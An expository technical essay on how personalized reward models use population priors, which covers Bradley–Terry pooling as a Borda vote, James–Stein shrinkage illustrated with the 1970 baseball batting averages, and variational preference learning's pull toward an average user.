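# Population priors in personalized reward models and the pull toward the majority

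## Learning one person's preferences from a few answers and many other people

A reward model scores an AI system's responses by predicting how much people will prefer each one to other responses. Companies use these scores to train chatbots, making high-scoring responses more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, ordinarily uses one set of scores for everybody. A personalized reward model lets the scores depend on the user, so that someone who likes short, blunt replies and someone who likes long, gentle ones can each get the kind they prefer.

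Few people will answer more than a handful of questions about their preferences, so a personalized reward model has to fill the gaps with what it has learned from other people. The population prior is the model's estimate of a person's preferences before it has any of that person's answers. Without a prior, personalization from a few answers would hardly work. But the prior also moves the estimate for an unusual person toward the group, sometimes so far that the model predicts the opposite of the person's stated preferences.

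### Preference pairs and the pooled reward model

People find it hard to spell out what makes a response good and much easier to pick the better of two. Developers therefore show a person two responses to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. Such a record is a preference pair. To turn preference pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

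P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give A a probability of 50%. A 1-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a 3-point lead to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The usual practice is to put everyone's preference pairs into one dataset, drop the record of who gave which answer, and fit a single model, called a pooled reward model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares this to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of everybody's. The paper gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the more popular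 response, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or it can give each response in proportion to its popularity, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A system that knows who is asking before it chooses can satisfy everyone. The paper also shows that, for a choice between two responses, choosing after the user is known never does worse on average than choosing before, and does better whenever users differ about which response is best.

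### Why pooling is already a vote

Where people mostly agree, it is reasonable to treat the pooled model as a measurement of each response's true quality, with averaging removing the noise in people's reports. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that where people want different things, fitting a single score is also preference aggregation, the combining of many people's preferences into one ranking. The training procedure then determines the voting rule, without anyone having discussed it.

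Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to preference data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects people's preferences but is missing from the data the model receives, such as who is answering, the date, or whether a rater was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness when one dataset mixes the two. In this setting, the Borda count of a response is its average win rate, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

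Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that when Bradley-Terry scores are fitted to the data as well as possible, the response with the higher average win rate gets the higher score. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its average win rate in the data, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate also rises with the score, so a response that wins more often in the data must have a higher score. They trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's.

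A win rate measures how many people prefer something, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it is then worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2 units to the average user. But if everyone answers according to their own interest, 80% of the preference pairs favour leaving the grant out. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those pairs scores that response higher by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.4 points, and the difference would be the same if the low-income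 students gained 1,000 units each.

With only two responses, the Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote. With more than two, it tends to favour responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over ones that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues repeat the old criticism that this rewards blandness. People with distinctive tastes do badly in both cases.

Ranking by Borda count is sometimes reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average usefulness if hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every response. They also prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from anonymous comparisons, so a better pooled model would not have been guaranteed to help the low-income students. The theorem linking pooled models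 to the Borda count assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models score all responses with shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple models of this kind can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. The Borda count is therefore best treated as what a pooled model approximates under favorable conditions.

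Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, measured how pooling reduces accuracy in a simulated population with two groups of equal size, one of which cared most about helpfulness and the other about honesty. Their pooled model picked the preferred response in 74.5% of test pairs on which the groups agreed, and in 49.9% of those on which they disagreed. The second result is expected, because any single ranking of a disputed pair is right for only one of the two equal groups.

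### Borrowing answers from similar people

The obvious remedy, fitting a separate reward model to each person's own answers, needs far more answers than people give. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, put the typical requirement at thousands of data points per user. They compared a pooled model, a separate model for each user, and a model in which users share structure. Language models simulated most of the users. The separate models performed poorly with few answers, and the shared-structure model needed about 25 times less data to reach the same performance.

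Real datasets contain far fewer than thousands of answers per person. PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models, is one of the main sources on individual preferences. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) set aside half of each person's PRISM conversations for testing, which left about 3.8 training examples per person. With so few examples, even a very simple individual model struggles. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) kept a pooled reward model and fitted just two extra numbers per person, to capture how that person uses a rating scale from 0 to 100. On PRISM, fitting those two numbers from a person's own ratings alone matched the pooled fit only once the person had given 20 ratings. With fewer ratings, the fit mostly reflects accidents such as a careless click, an odd prompt or a bad mood.

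Recommendation systems for films and shops more or less solved this problem long ago with collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's preferences from those of a group. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each response, and nearly all the cells are empty. To fill an empty cell, the system uses other rows that agree with that user's row wherever both have entries. *Collaborative Filtering by Personality Diagnosis* (2013) notes that this can only work if human preferences are correlated. Otherwise, knowing that two people agree on ten things would not help predict whether they agree on an eleventh.

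Choi and colleagues built a reward model on this idea. They simulated 10,000 users, in one version with exactly 8 answers each, and linked every user to the responses that user had liked or disliked. Two users rarely judge the same response, but if Anna and Ben both liked one response, and Ben and Carla both liked another, some information about Carla can reach Anna through Ben. The method passes information along these links to produce a list of numbers describing each user, which steers the reward model. For a newcomer, it finds existing users connected to them through shared likes, checks how well each one's predicted preferences match the newcomer's few answers, and takes a weighted average of their lists. In a harder simulation with four groups and 16 answers from each newcomer, the method predicted newcomers' choices with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for the pooled model.

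The weights in that average are positive and sum to one, so a newcomer's description always falls within the range of existing users, though the newcomer's own answers determine how much each existing user counts. Someone whose tastes lie outside that range gets the nearest mixture available. Among other personalized reward models, low-rank models build every user's reward from the same few components in different proportions, and latent-variable models compress a user's answers into a short hidden description. All of these models use other people's data to fill in what the user's own answers leave open.

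### How much weight a person's own answers get

The simplest form of this borrowing ignores similarity between users and uses only the population mean. Take one taste, such as how strongly a person prefers detailed answers to brief ones, and measure it on a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for detail. The estimate for a person is then

estimate = ω × own average + (1 − ω) × population mean

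with

ω = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of answers the person has given. The spread between people, τ², is the variance of their true preferences around the population mean. The noise per answer, σ², is the variance of a single answer around the person's own true preference. The own-data weight ω, between 0 and 1, is the share of the estimate that comes from the person's own data. Shrinkage is the statistical term for moving an estimate away from a person's own data and toward a common value, called the shrinkage target, which here is the population mean. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that shrinkage can give more accurate estimates than individual averages.

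The formula for ω balances two kinds of error. A person's own average contains noise with variance σ²/n. The population mean avoids this noise but ignores how the person differs from others, which adds an average squared error of τ². A blend that puts weight ω on the person's own average has an expected squared error of ω²σ²/n + (1 − ω)²τ², which the formula minimizes. The person's own answers therefore get more weight when people differ a lot (large τ²) and less when the answers are noisy or few. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, ω is 0.2 after one answer, 0.5 after four, 0.8 after sixteen and 0.9 after thirty-six.

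Raj applies this formula to the two rating-scale numbers mentioned above. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the version for several tastes at once, which marketing researchers use to estimate an individual shopper's tastes from ten or twenty choices. They note that it is exact for numerical measurements with normally distributed noise but only approximate for choices between options. Preference pairs are choices, so the formula only approximates how reward models behave.

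Now suppose the population mean is +1, so the average person prefers detail, with τ² = 1 and σ² = 4 as before. A user gives four answers that average −0.5, on the whole favoring brief responses. With n = 4, ω is 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = +0.25. The model therefore predicts that the user prefers detailed responses, even though the user's own answers favor brief ones. If further answers kept the average at −0.5, the estimate would reach zero at the eighth answer and turn negative at the ninth.

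A user whose answers average +2.5 is just as far from the population mean, but on the other side, so shrinkage moves the estimate by the same 0.75, to +1.75. The model understates how much this person likes detail but still picks the right response. Shrinkage toward the mean can reverse a preference only for people on the minority side of a question.

The reversal is a good bet on the model's own assumptions. If preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, about 64% of the users who give this set of answers prefer detail, and their four answers were misleading by chance. A company that wants to be right about as many users as possible should use +0.25. But for a user whose true preference is −0.5, the shrunken estimate gets the direction right only 31% of the time, compared with 69% for the plain average of four answers. Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate for atypical users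 like this one, whose true preferences lie far from the population average, while the accuracy it gains mostly benefits others.

Some evidence shows both the gain and the cost of shrinkage. On PRISM, Raj found that shrinkage did worse than the pooled fit at around 3 ratings per person but beat it from 5 onward, and counted 71.9% of raters as helped and 28.1% as hurt. These results concern a correction for how each person uses the rating scale. The correction stretches or shifts a person's scores and almost never changes their order, so the results don't show how often shrinkage reverses a preference. Raj also warns that people with few ratings are pulled hardest toward the average, which matters if they come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. Liu and Zhang, who studied yogurt purchases, argue that standard shrinkage distorts estimates most for atypical consumers when each has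 10 to 40 recorded purchases.

How far a real system pulls its unusual users can be measured, and it depends on τ², σ², n and how well the system can tell which other people a user resembles. It is less clear whether personalization removes the need to aggregate many people's preferences or repeats the aggregation inside its estimate of each person. A pooled reward model settles disagreement by something close to a vote. A personalized model seems to avoid the vote, but its estimates still include other people's preferences through the population mean, which made up half of the estimate in the example above.

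## The baseball example of shrinkage and its cost to exceptional players

The own-data weight ω depends on the spread between people, τ², which nobody knows in advance. Charles Stein's work in the 1950s led to a way of estimating the weight from the data, with a guarantee about the total error of the resulting estimates. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives the best-known illustration, predicting the batting averages of 18 baseball players. One of them, Roberto Clemente, has since become the standard example of an exceptional person for whom shrinkage gives a worse estimate, although the harm is less clear in his data than his use as an example suggests.

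### Stein's paradox

Suppose someone measures several unknown quantities once each, and every measurement contains independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. The expected squared error is then 1 per quantity, or k in total for k quantities. Stein proved that with three or more quantities, other estimates have a lower expected total error, whatever the true values are. In 1961 he and his student Willard James published a simple formula that achieves this, now called the James–Stein estimator:

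estimateᵢ = c + ω̂ (xᵢ − c), with ω̂ = 1 − (k − 2)/S

Here xᵢ is the measurement of quantity i, c is a shrinkage target fixed in advance, and S is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − c)². The factor ω̂ estimates the own-data weight. If the true values lie far from the target, S is large and ω̂ is close to 1. If the measurements vary around the target only slightly more than they would from noise alone, ω̂ is close to 0. Statisticians often use the average of all the measurements as the target, which requires at least four quantities and changes k − 2 to k − 3.

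*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, the first chapter of Bradley Efron's 2010 textbook *Large-Scale Inference*, gives a short proof. Moving the estimates away from the measurements adds the average squared distance moved, which is the average of (k − 2)²/S, to the expected total error. But it also makes the estimates respond less to the noise, which lowers the expected error by twice as much. The expected total is therefore k minus the average of (k − 2)²/S, which is always less than k. If every true value equals the target, the expected total is 2. If the target is badly wrong, S is huge and the reduction is tiny.

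This holds even for unrelated quantities. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, retell an example from 1977 that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Shrinking all 19 numbers toward their common average still lowers the expected total error, though the batters' records contain no information about Chicago's cars. The estimates can even be inconsistent with one another. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign and 60% domestic, both figures move down toward an average of about 27%, and the two estimates no longer add up to 100%. Stein's theorem therefore doesn't show that people's data are informative about one another. The reduction in error is large only when the true values lie close together.

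The theorem depends on adding up the errors. No method beats the plain measurement of a single quantity at every possible true value, so none can guarantee an improvement for each quantity separately. *Weak Versus Strong Dominance of Shrinkage Estimators* (2021) compares the methods on the full matrix of their errors, which covers individual quantities and combinations of them, and concludes that the paradox then disappears. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, treat Stein's result as a warning against judging estimates by any single number, since mixing unrelated data can lower the summed error.

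### Eighteen batters in 1970

A batting average is a player's hits divided by his official attempts, called at-bats. Efron and Morris wanted to predict each player's average over the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 at-bats. They included Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be harder for Stein's method. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on April 26 or May 3.

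They first converted the averages to a scale on which the noise in 45 at-bats has a variance of about 1. On that scale ω̂ was 0.209, so each prediction was a weighted average of about 21% the player's own record and 79% the group average. The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, which were closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. The table shows seven of the players, with the values converted back to batting averages.

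| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season | Miss of own average | Miss of shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 | .054 | .056 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 | .080 | .012 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 | .111 | .055 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 | .014 | .029 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 | .004 | .028 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 | .138 | .072 |
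| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 | .044 | .039 |

Shrinkage barely hurt Clemente's estimate, since his own average missed by .054 and the shrunken estimate by .056. If he had made 126 hits in the rest of the season instead of 127, the shrunken estimate would have been closer. Efron's textbook chapter applies the formula to the batting averages without converting them first and gets .294 for Clemente, which is closer than his own average. Shrinkage hurt only two other players, Swoboda and Rodriguez, and it hurt both more than Clemente. They were weak hitters, and shrinkage moved their estimates up toward the group.

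Both predictions for Clemente were poor, one too high and the other too low. The best prediction would have put a weight of about 0.6 on his own record, roughly three times what the formula gave it. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) uses the name "Clemente problem" for the way low total error can hide poor performance on genuinely unusual cases. Baseball fans already knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, but the formula treated him as an ordinary member of a less talented group.

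Even a star's .400 needed some shrinkage, because the players at the top of an early-season table tend to be both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't last. Morris and Lysy (2012) give the mathematical reason in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*. The highest measurement is never lower than the best player's, and sometimes it is higher because a luckier player overtakes him, so on average it exceeds the highest true value.

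Among the 18 batters, the four with the best starts averaged .367 at first and about .286 afterward, while the three with the worst starts went from .178 to .267. Most of the early gap between the two groups was noise, which is also why shrinkage did so well overall. Efron and Morris estimated that, on the converted scale, the standard deviation of the players' true abilities was only about half that of the noise.

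Thurman Munson's start was almost as extreme as Clemente's, at the other end of the table, but he finished with the second-best average of the 18 players. Shrinkage halved the error in his estimate on the converted scale. Nobody could have known from 45 at-bats alone that Clemente's start reflected mostly skill and Munson's mostly bad luck.

### Adding up errors across people

Stein's guarantee applies to the equally weighted sum of everyone's squared errors. A method can lower this sum while making one person's estimate worse, as long as the other errors fall by more in total. Utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, allows the same kind of trade, so the James–Stein estimator can be read as a utilitarian calculation with accuracy in place of welfare.

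Shrinkage looks easy to defend in the baseball data because it raised Clemente's squared error by about 0.09 on the converted scale and lowered Munson's by about 3.55. Squaring also gives large misses more weight, so reducing the worst errors lowers the total most.

A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows that shrinkage can improve most estimates while making an exceptional one worse. Nine of its ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 runs, shrinking toward zero lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary values, but the error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04. The chapter describes protecting such cases as protecting them from the "tyranny of the majority".

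The loss can be much larger. Efron and Morris note that one person's expected squared error under the James–Stein estimator can reach about k/4 times that of the person's own measurement, a factor of about 4.6 for 18 players. The worst case is a single outlier among nearly identical people. Their similarity makes S small, which keeps ω̂ low for everyone. If the outlier is d noise standard deviations from the target, shrinkage moves the estimate by roughly dk/(k + d²). This is largest when d² = k, where it equals √k/2 and its square is k/4. In a group of 10,000 the factor could in theory reach 2,500, but only for someone 100 noise standard deviations from everyone else, which is hardly possible when each person gives only a few answers.

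Morris and Lysy describe a case where the people responsible might well dispute the equal weights. They scored ten New York hospitals, each of which had treated about 550 patients, on the results of heart bypass surgery in 1992, with the statewide average at zero and a noise variance of 1. The scores ran from −2.15 to 2.05. Their squares added up to 11.62, when noise alone would give about 10, so ω̂ was only 0.312 and the best hospital's score fell from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total expected squared error fell from 10 to 4.5. This figure is theoretical, since nobody knows the hospitals' true quality, and it doesn't mean that each hospital's error fell to 0.45. Some errors may have risen, if others fell by more.

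Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would agree to weight errors at every hospital equally. A mistake about a children's hospital, or about the only hospital in a remote area, might matter more than a mistake about one of several in a city. If the weights are unequal enough, the James–Stein estimator no longer beats the plain scores for every set of true values. In the ten-value simulation, for example, the nine ordinary values gained 2.95 in total and the outlier lost 0.96, so shrinkage does more harm than good once the outlier's errors count about three times as much as each of the others'.

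For any fixed set of weights, statisticians can find a shrinkage method that beats the plain scores, but that method may not beat them for a different set. Only the plain scores have a worst-case error as low as any method can guarantee, whatever the weights. Vassend and colleagues, citing Lawrence Brown, add that Stein's result holds for a surprisingly wide range of weights. The objection is therefore strongest when errors about a few people matter far more than errors about the rest.

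Vassend and colleagues argue that the data cannot settle whether to minimize the total error or each error separately, because that is a choice of goals. Two people with the same evidence can reasonably give different estimates if one cares about the total and the other about each case. In *Rejoinder*, his reply to commentators, Efron (2010) imagines that the baseball figures were cure rates for 18 experimental drugs. Pulling the best drug's estimate down from .400 to .294 might then seem less desirable, because someone looking for a cure cares much more about the best drug than about the average error across all 18.

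A company with a million users has reason to care about total error, but each user cares about the error in their own estimate. The theorem does not settle the moral question of whether the company may trade one user's accuracy for another's.

### When shrinkage is the best guess for each person

A Bayesian can reply that shrinkage doesn't sacrifice accuracy for one player to improve it for others. Suppose batting ability follows a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, and a player's 45 at-bats are all anyone knows about him. The shrunken estimate is then the average true ability of all the players who would start the season with that record. No other estimate has a lower expected squared error for him, given what is known. The same would be true if he were the only player being estimated.

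Efron's example of twins shows why this can be reasonable. A friend of his was expecting twin boys and asked how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had said that one-third of twins are identical, which makes the odds 1 to 2. Identical twins are always the same sex, while fraternal twins are the same sex only half the time, so learning that both are boys doubles the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. This answer depends heavily on data about other twins, but it is still the best answer for this mother.

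The reply works only if one actually believes that the people come from a common population. Vassend and colleagues argue that Bayesians whose probabilities express their actual beliefs have no reason to combine quantities they consider unrelated. Such Bayesians would shrink the batters' estimates toward each other but leave the estimate for the Chicago cars unchanged. A chatbot's users are plausibly related to each other more as the batters are than as the batters and cars are, since they share languages, needs and many tastes.

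Even when the belief is correct, it describes accuracy averaged over the population. Statisticians call expected squared error risk, and the Bayesian argument concerns prior-averaged risk, the average over everyone who might be drawn from the prior. Fixed-person risk is the expected squared error for one particular person, averaged over the noise in the answers that person might give. Write v for the noise variance of a person's own average (σ²/n in the earlier formula) and d for the distance between the person's true value and the population mean. If ω is fixed, then

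fixed-person risk = ω²v + (1 − ω)²d²

The person's own average always has a risk of v. Averaging the shrinkage formula over the population replaces d² with τ² and gives a risk of ωv, which is less than v. With the baseball values, ω = 0.209 and v = 1, so shrinkage cuts the average risk by 79%. The risk is 0.04 for a player of average ability, but it grows with distance from the mean and reaches about 2.5 at 2 noise standard deviations.

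Shrinkage raises a person's risk when d is greater than √(2τ² + v). For the batters this limit is about 1.24, and if abilities are normally distributed, fewer than 2% of players lie beyond it. Clemente's average for the rest of the season puts him about 1.22 from the mean, just below the limit. If that average was his true ability, shrinkage barely changed his risk, which fits the near tie between his two predictions.

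A reward model has to get the direction of a preference right, and squared error is a poor guide to whether it does. For the earlier user with a true preference of −0.5 and a population mean of +1, v is 1 after four answers and the limit is √3, or about 1.73. This user is 1.5 from the mean, which is within the limit, so shrinkage lowers the expected squared error from 1 to about 0.81, but it usually reverses the preference. Shrinkage can therefore bring the estimate closer to the truth on average while making the model choose the wrong response more often.

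The Bayesian estimate averages over the people who might have given the observed answers, while fixed-person risk averages over the answers a particular person might have given. If a company has independent evidence that someone is unusual, the Bayesian should use it, just as a forecaster should use Clemente's earlier seasons. Vassend and colleagues suggest leaving known outstanding players out of the shrinkage. This doesn't help someone who alone knows that their tastes are unusual, because to the company their few answers still look like those of a more typical user who answered carelessly.

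### Limiting the pull on extreme cases

In an earlier article, Efron and Morris proposed compromises between the usual Bayesian estimate and a person's own measurement, because the usual estimate has high risk for anyone far from the prior mean. Their limited translation estimator uses the James–Stein estimate but never moves more than a fixed distance from the person's own measurement, which limits the pull on extreme cases without changing the estimate for ordinary ones.

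Efron and Morris tried two caps on how far shrinkage could move a player's estimate in the baseball data, one of about 0.9 noise standard deviations and a tighter one of 0.68. Without a cap, the James–Stein estimator moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 noise standard deviations.

| Method | Clemente (actual .346) | Munson (actual .316) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own average | .400 | .178 | 17.56 |
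| James–Stein | .290 | .244 | 5.01 |
| Cap of about 0.9 | .334 | .233 | about 4.5 |
| Cap of 0.68 | .351 | .218 | about 5.8 |

Both caps give much better estimates for Clemente. The tighter one also lowers the largest expected squared error any one player could have from 4.60 to 1.52, while keeping 80% of the expected reduction in total error. According to the textbook chapter, a cap of one standard deviation gives up only about 10% of the reduction. On these 18 players, the looser cap even had a lower total error than the James–Stein estimator, but that was luck, helped by including a player known to be exceptional.

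The caps increased the error in Munson's estimate by keeping it closer to his early results, which were extreme mainly because of bad luck. A cap limits shrinkage for everyone with extreme data, including people whose data are misleading. In a personalized reward model, it would help users with truly unusual tastes and hurt users whose first few answers happened to be unrepresentative.

A second remedy changes the assumption about how people differ. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the Clemente problem to using squared error with a normal prior. Under a normal prior, every player's estimate moves the same proportion of the way to the mean, so the most extreme estimates move the furthest. Assuming a larger spread among players would weaken the pull on Clemente's estimate, but it would weaken the pull on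 ordinary players' estimates by the same proportion.

Pericchi and Perez instead use heavy-tailed priors, which treat very unusual people as rare but not practically impossible. A normal prior makes extreme abilities so improbable that the model attributes most of an extreme record to luck. With a heavier tail, real ability becomes a more plausible explanation. Under a double exponential prior, whose tails fall off more slowly than the normal's, the estimate's shift toward the population average levels off as the data become more extreme, much as with a cap. Under a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, the shift eventually shrinks, until the model relies almost entirely on the person's own data.

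They refitted the 18 batters with all three priors, matching the width of the middle half of each distribution. Clemente's estimate was .290 with the normal prior, .304 with the double exponential and .314 with the Cauchy. Mean squared error, in thousandths on the batting-average scale, was 1.196, 1.187 and 1.137 respectively, compared with 4.184 for the players' own averages. The heavy-tailed priors shrank Clemente's estimate less and also slightly lowered the total error.

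These gains are small, and they come from one dataset of 18 players that includes an exceptional one by design. If abilities followed the normal prior, the normal-prior estimate would have the lowest expected total error, and a heavier-tailed prior would be somewhat less accurate. Two standard scores for comparing models slightly favored the normal prior, though the differences were too small to be conclusive. Munson's estimate moved in the wrong direction again, from .245 to .238. Of all the models tried, a more elaborate version with a Cauchy prior had the lowest total error, but it did little to improve Clemente's estimate, which was .291.

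With enough people, the data can show how heavy the tails should be. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, uses an example of 6,033 genes, each scored on how much its activity differs between prostate cancer patients and healthy men. Most genes have no real difference and a few have a large one. The James–Stein estimator multiplies every score by 0.224, so a gene that scores 4 gets an estimate of 0.901. A more flexible method, which learns the shape of the distribution from all the scores, gives the same gene an estimate of 2.555.

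This method needs thousands of cases, and Efron sees little hope of recovering such detail from 20 or fewer. A company with many users might have enough. But the method also shrinks scores between −2 and 2 almost to zero, further than the James–Stein estimator does, because nearly all the genes in that range are ordinary. Pericchi and Perez find that their heavy-tailed priors also shrink estimates near the center more than the normal prior does. If people's tastes had a similar distribution, estimates for users with very unusual tastes would rely more on their own data, while users with mildly unusual tastes would be harder to distinguish from the average, and their estimates could end up closer to it than under a normal prior.

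## Variational preference learning and its collapse to a single average user

Preference pairs are harder to shrink than batting averages because they are text rather than numbers, and a company rarely knows in advance which tastes to measure. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a neural network to find them. The method turns a user's answers into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, and gives that vector to the reward model. It has an explicit population prior, which shrinks estimates much as the baseball formula does. It can also fail completely, giving every user the same reward model regardless of their answers.

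### Turning answers into a hidden vector

The method trains an encoder network and a decoder network together. The encoder receives a few preference pairs from one user. A language model first converts each response, along with its prompt, into numbers that summarize the text. The encoder combines these summaries, taking into account which response the user preferred, and produces a normal distribution over possible hidden vectors. For each dimension of the vector, the mean is the best guess about the user, and the variance shows how uncertain that guess is.

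The decoder is a reward model with one extra input, a vector z drawn from the user's distribution. It takes z and the summary of a new response and produces a score. The Bradley–Terry formula converts differences between scores into probabilities as usual. Two users can therefore get different scores for the same response, even though they share a decoder.

Nobody tells the networks what kinds of users exist or what the dimensions of z should mean. Training repeatedly picks a user, encodes some of that user's pairs and checks how well the resulting scores predict the user's choices. It adjusts both networks to maximize the following quantity, averaged over users:

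E[log P(user's choices | z)] − β · KL(q(z | user's answers) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution for the user, and E is the average over vectors drawn from it. The first term is higher when the scores make the user's actual choices more probable. The prior p(z) is the distribution assumed for a user who hasn't answered anything, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior and is zero only when the two are identical. The second term therefore penalizes differences between q and the prior, with weight β.

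For a dimension with mean m and variance s², the divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). With the variance at 1, moving a user's mean from 0 to 1 adds 0.5β to the loss, and moving it from 0 to 2 adds 2β. An unusual position in the hidden space therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss on the user's choices by more than this penalty.

### The penalty as a prior

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analyze a simpler model of the same family, in which the data are a linear function of z plus normal noise. The best encoder then has an exact formula. Take a single taste equal to w times z, so that its variance across people is τ² = w², and suppose a user gives n answers that each measure it with noise variance σ². For a fixed w, the own-data weight is

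ω = τ² / (τ² + βσ²/n)

When β = 1, this is the shrinkage formula from the baseball and chatbot examples. Raising β has the same effect as making every answer noisier. With τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and four answers, ω is 0.91 at β = 0.1, 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.33 at β = 2. The real decoder is not linear, so the formula is again only a guide.

The penalty pulls users toward zero in the hidden space, and the decoder determines what zero means. Users whose answers reveal little about them end up near zero, so the decoder learns to predict their choices by scoring responses as a typical user would. A new user with few or ambiguous preference pairs lands in the same place and gets the same scores.

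Ambiguous answers matter as much as scarce ones. Suppose 80% of users belong to a common type and 20% to a rare one, and each type gives its typical answer to a question only 60% of the time. Each rare-type answer then multiplies the odds that the user is of the rare type by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds start at 1 to 4, so it takes four such answers before the user is more likely to be of the rare type. If each type gave its typical answer 90% of the time, one would be enough. Questions that both types answer the same way don't help distinguish them.

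### The original experiments

In 2024 no large dataset recorded the conflicting preferences of many real people, so Poddar and colleagues simulated users. In their Pets dataset, two types of user agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. Their other language datasets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, come from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses scored on several qualities. Each simulated user in these two datasets cares about only one quality. UF-P-2 has one type of user who values helpfulness and one who values honesty, and UF-P-4 adds one who values instruction-following and one who values truthfulness.

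The comparison included a pooled reward model and distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem on Borda counts. Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each response, which can show that people disagree but not what a particular user wants. The table gives the percentage of test pairs for which each method, using the small language model GPT-2, picked the preferred response.

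| Dataset | Pairs from each user | Pooled | Distributional | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 1–4 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Pets, cats against dogs | 1–4 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UF-P-2 | 8 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UF-P-4 | 2–8 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

With a larger model, Llama 2 7B, the variational method reached 76.4% on UF-P-2, compared with 47.2% for the pooled model. It also worked in simulated robot tasks. In one, five users ranked five places where a household robot could leave a bowl. Most preferred the desk, and the pooled model learned only that preference, while the variational method recovered all five rankings.

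Poddar and colleagues conclude that their method can serve under-represented groups that a standard reward model would ignore. The bowl task supports this on a small scale, but in UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 the types are equally common, so those results don't show how a small minority would fare. The simulated users were also unusually easy to identify. Their answers always followed their type, and in UF-P-2 and Pets the pairs given to the encoder covered only questions on which the types disagree. In principle one answer was enough to identify a user's type, so there was little reason for shrinkage. Poddar and colleagues also set β to 0 on the UltraFeedback datasets, which switched the penalty off.

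In tests with 25% of a user's answers flipped, the variational method still beat the alternatives. With 50% flipped, the answers contained no information, and accuracy fell to that of the pooled model. The paper presents this as a safe fallback, which it is for a user with common tastes, but an unusual user gets the majority's reward model. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the method fell back to an average or confidently assigned users to the wrong types. When two equally common types always disagree, assigning users to types at random is right half the time, the same as a pooled model.

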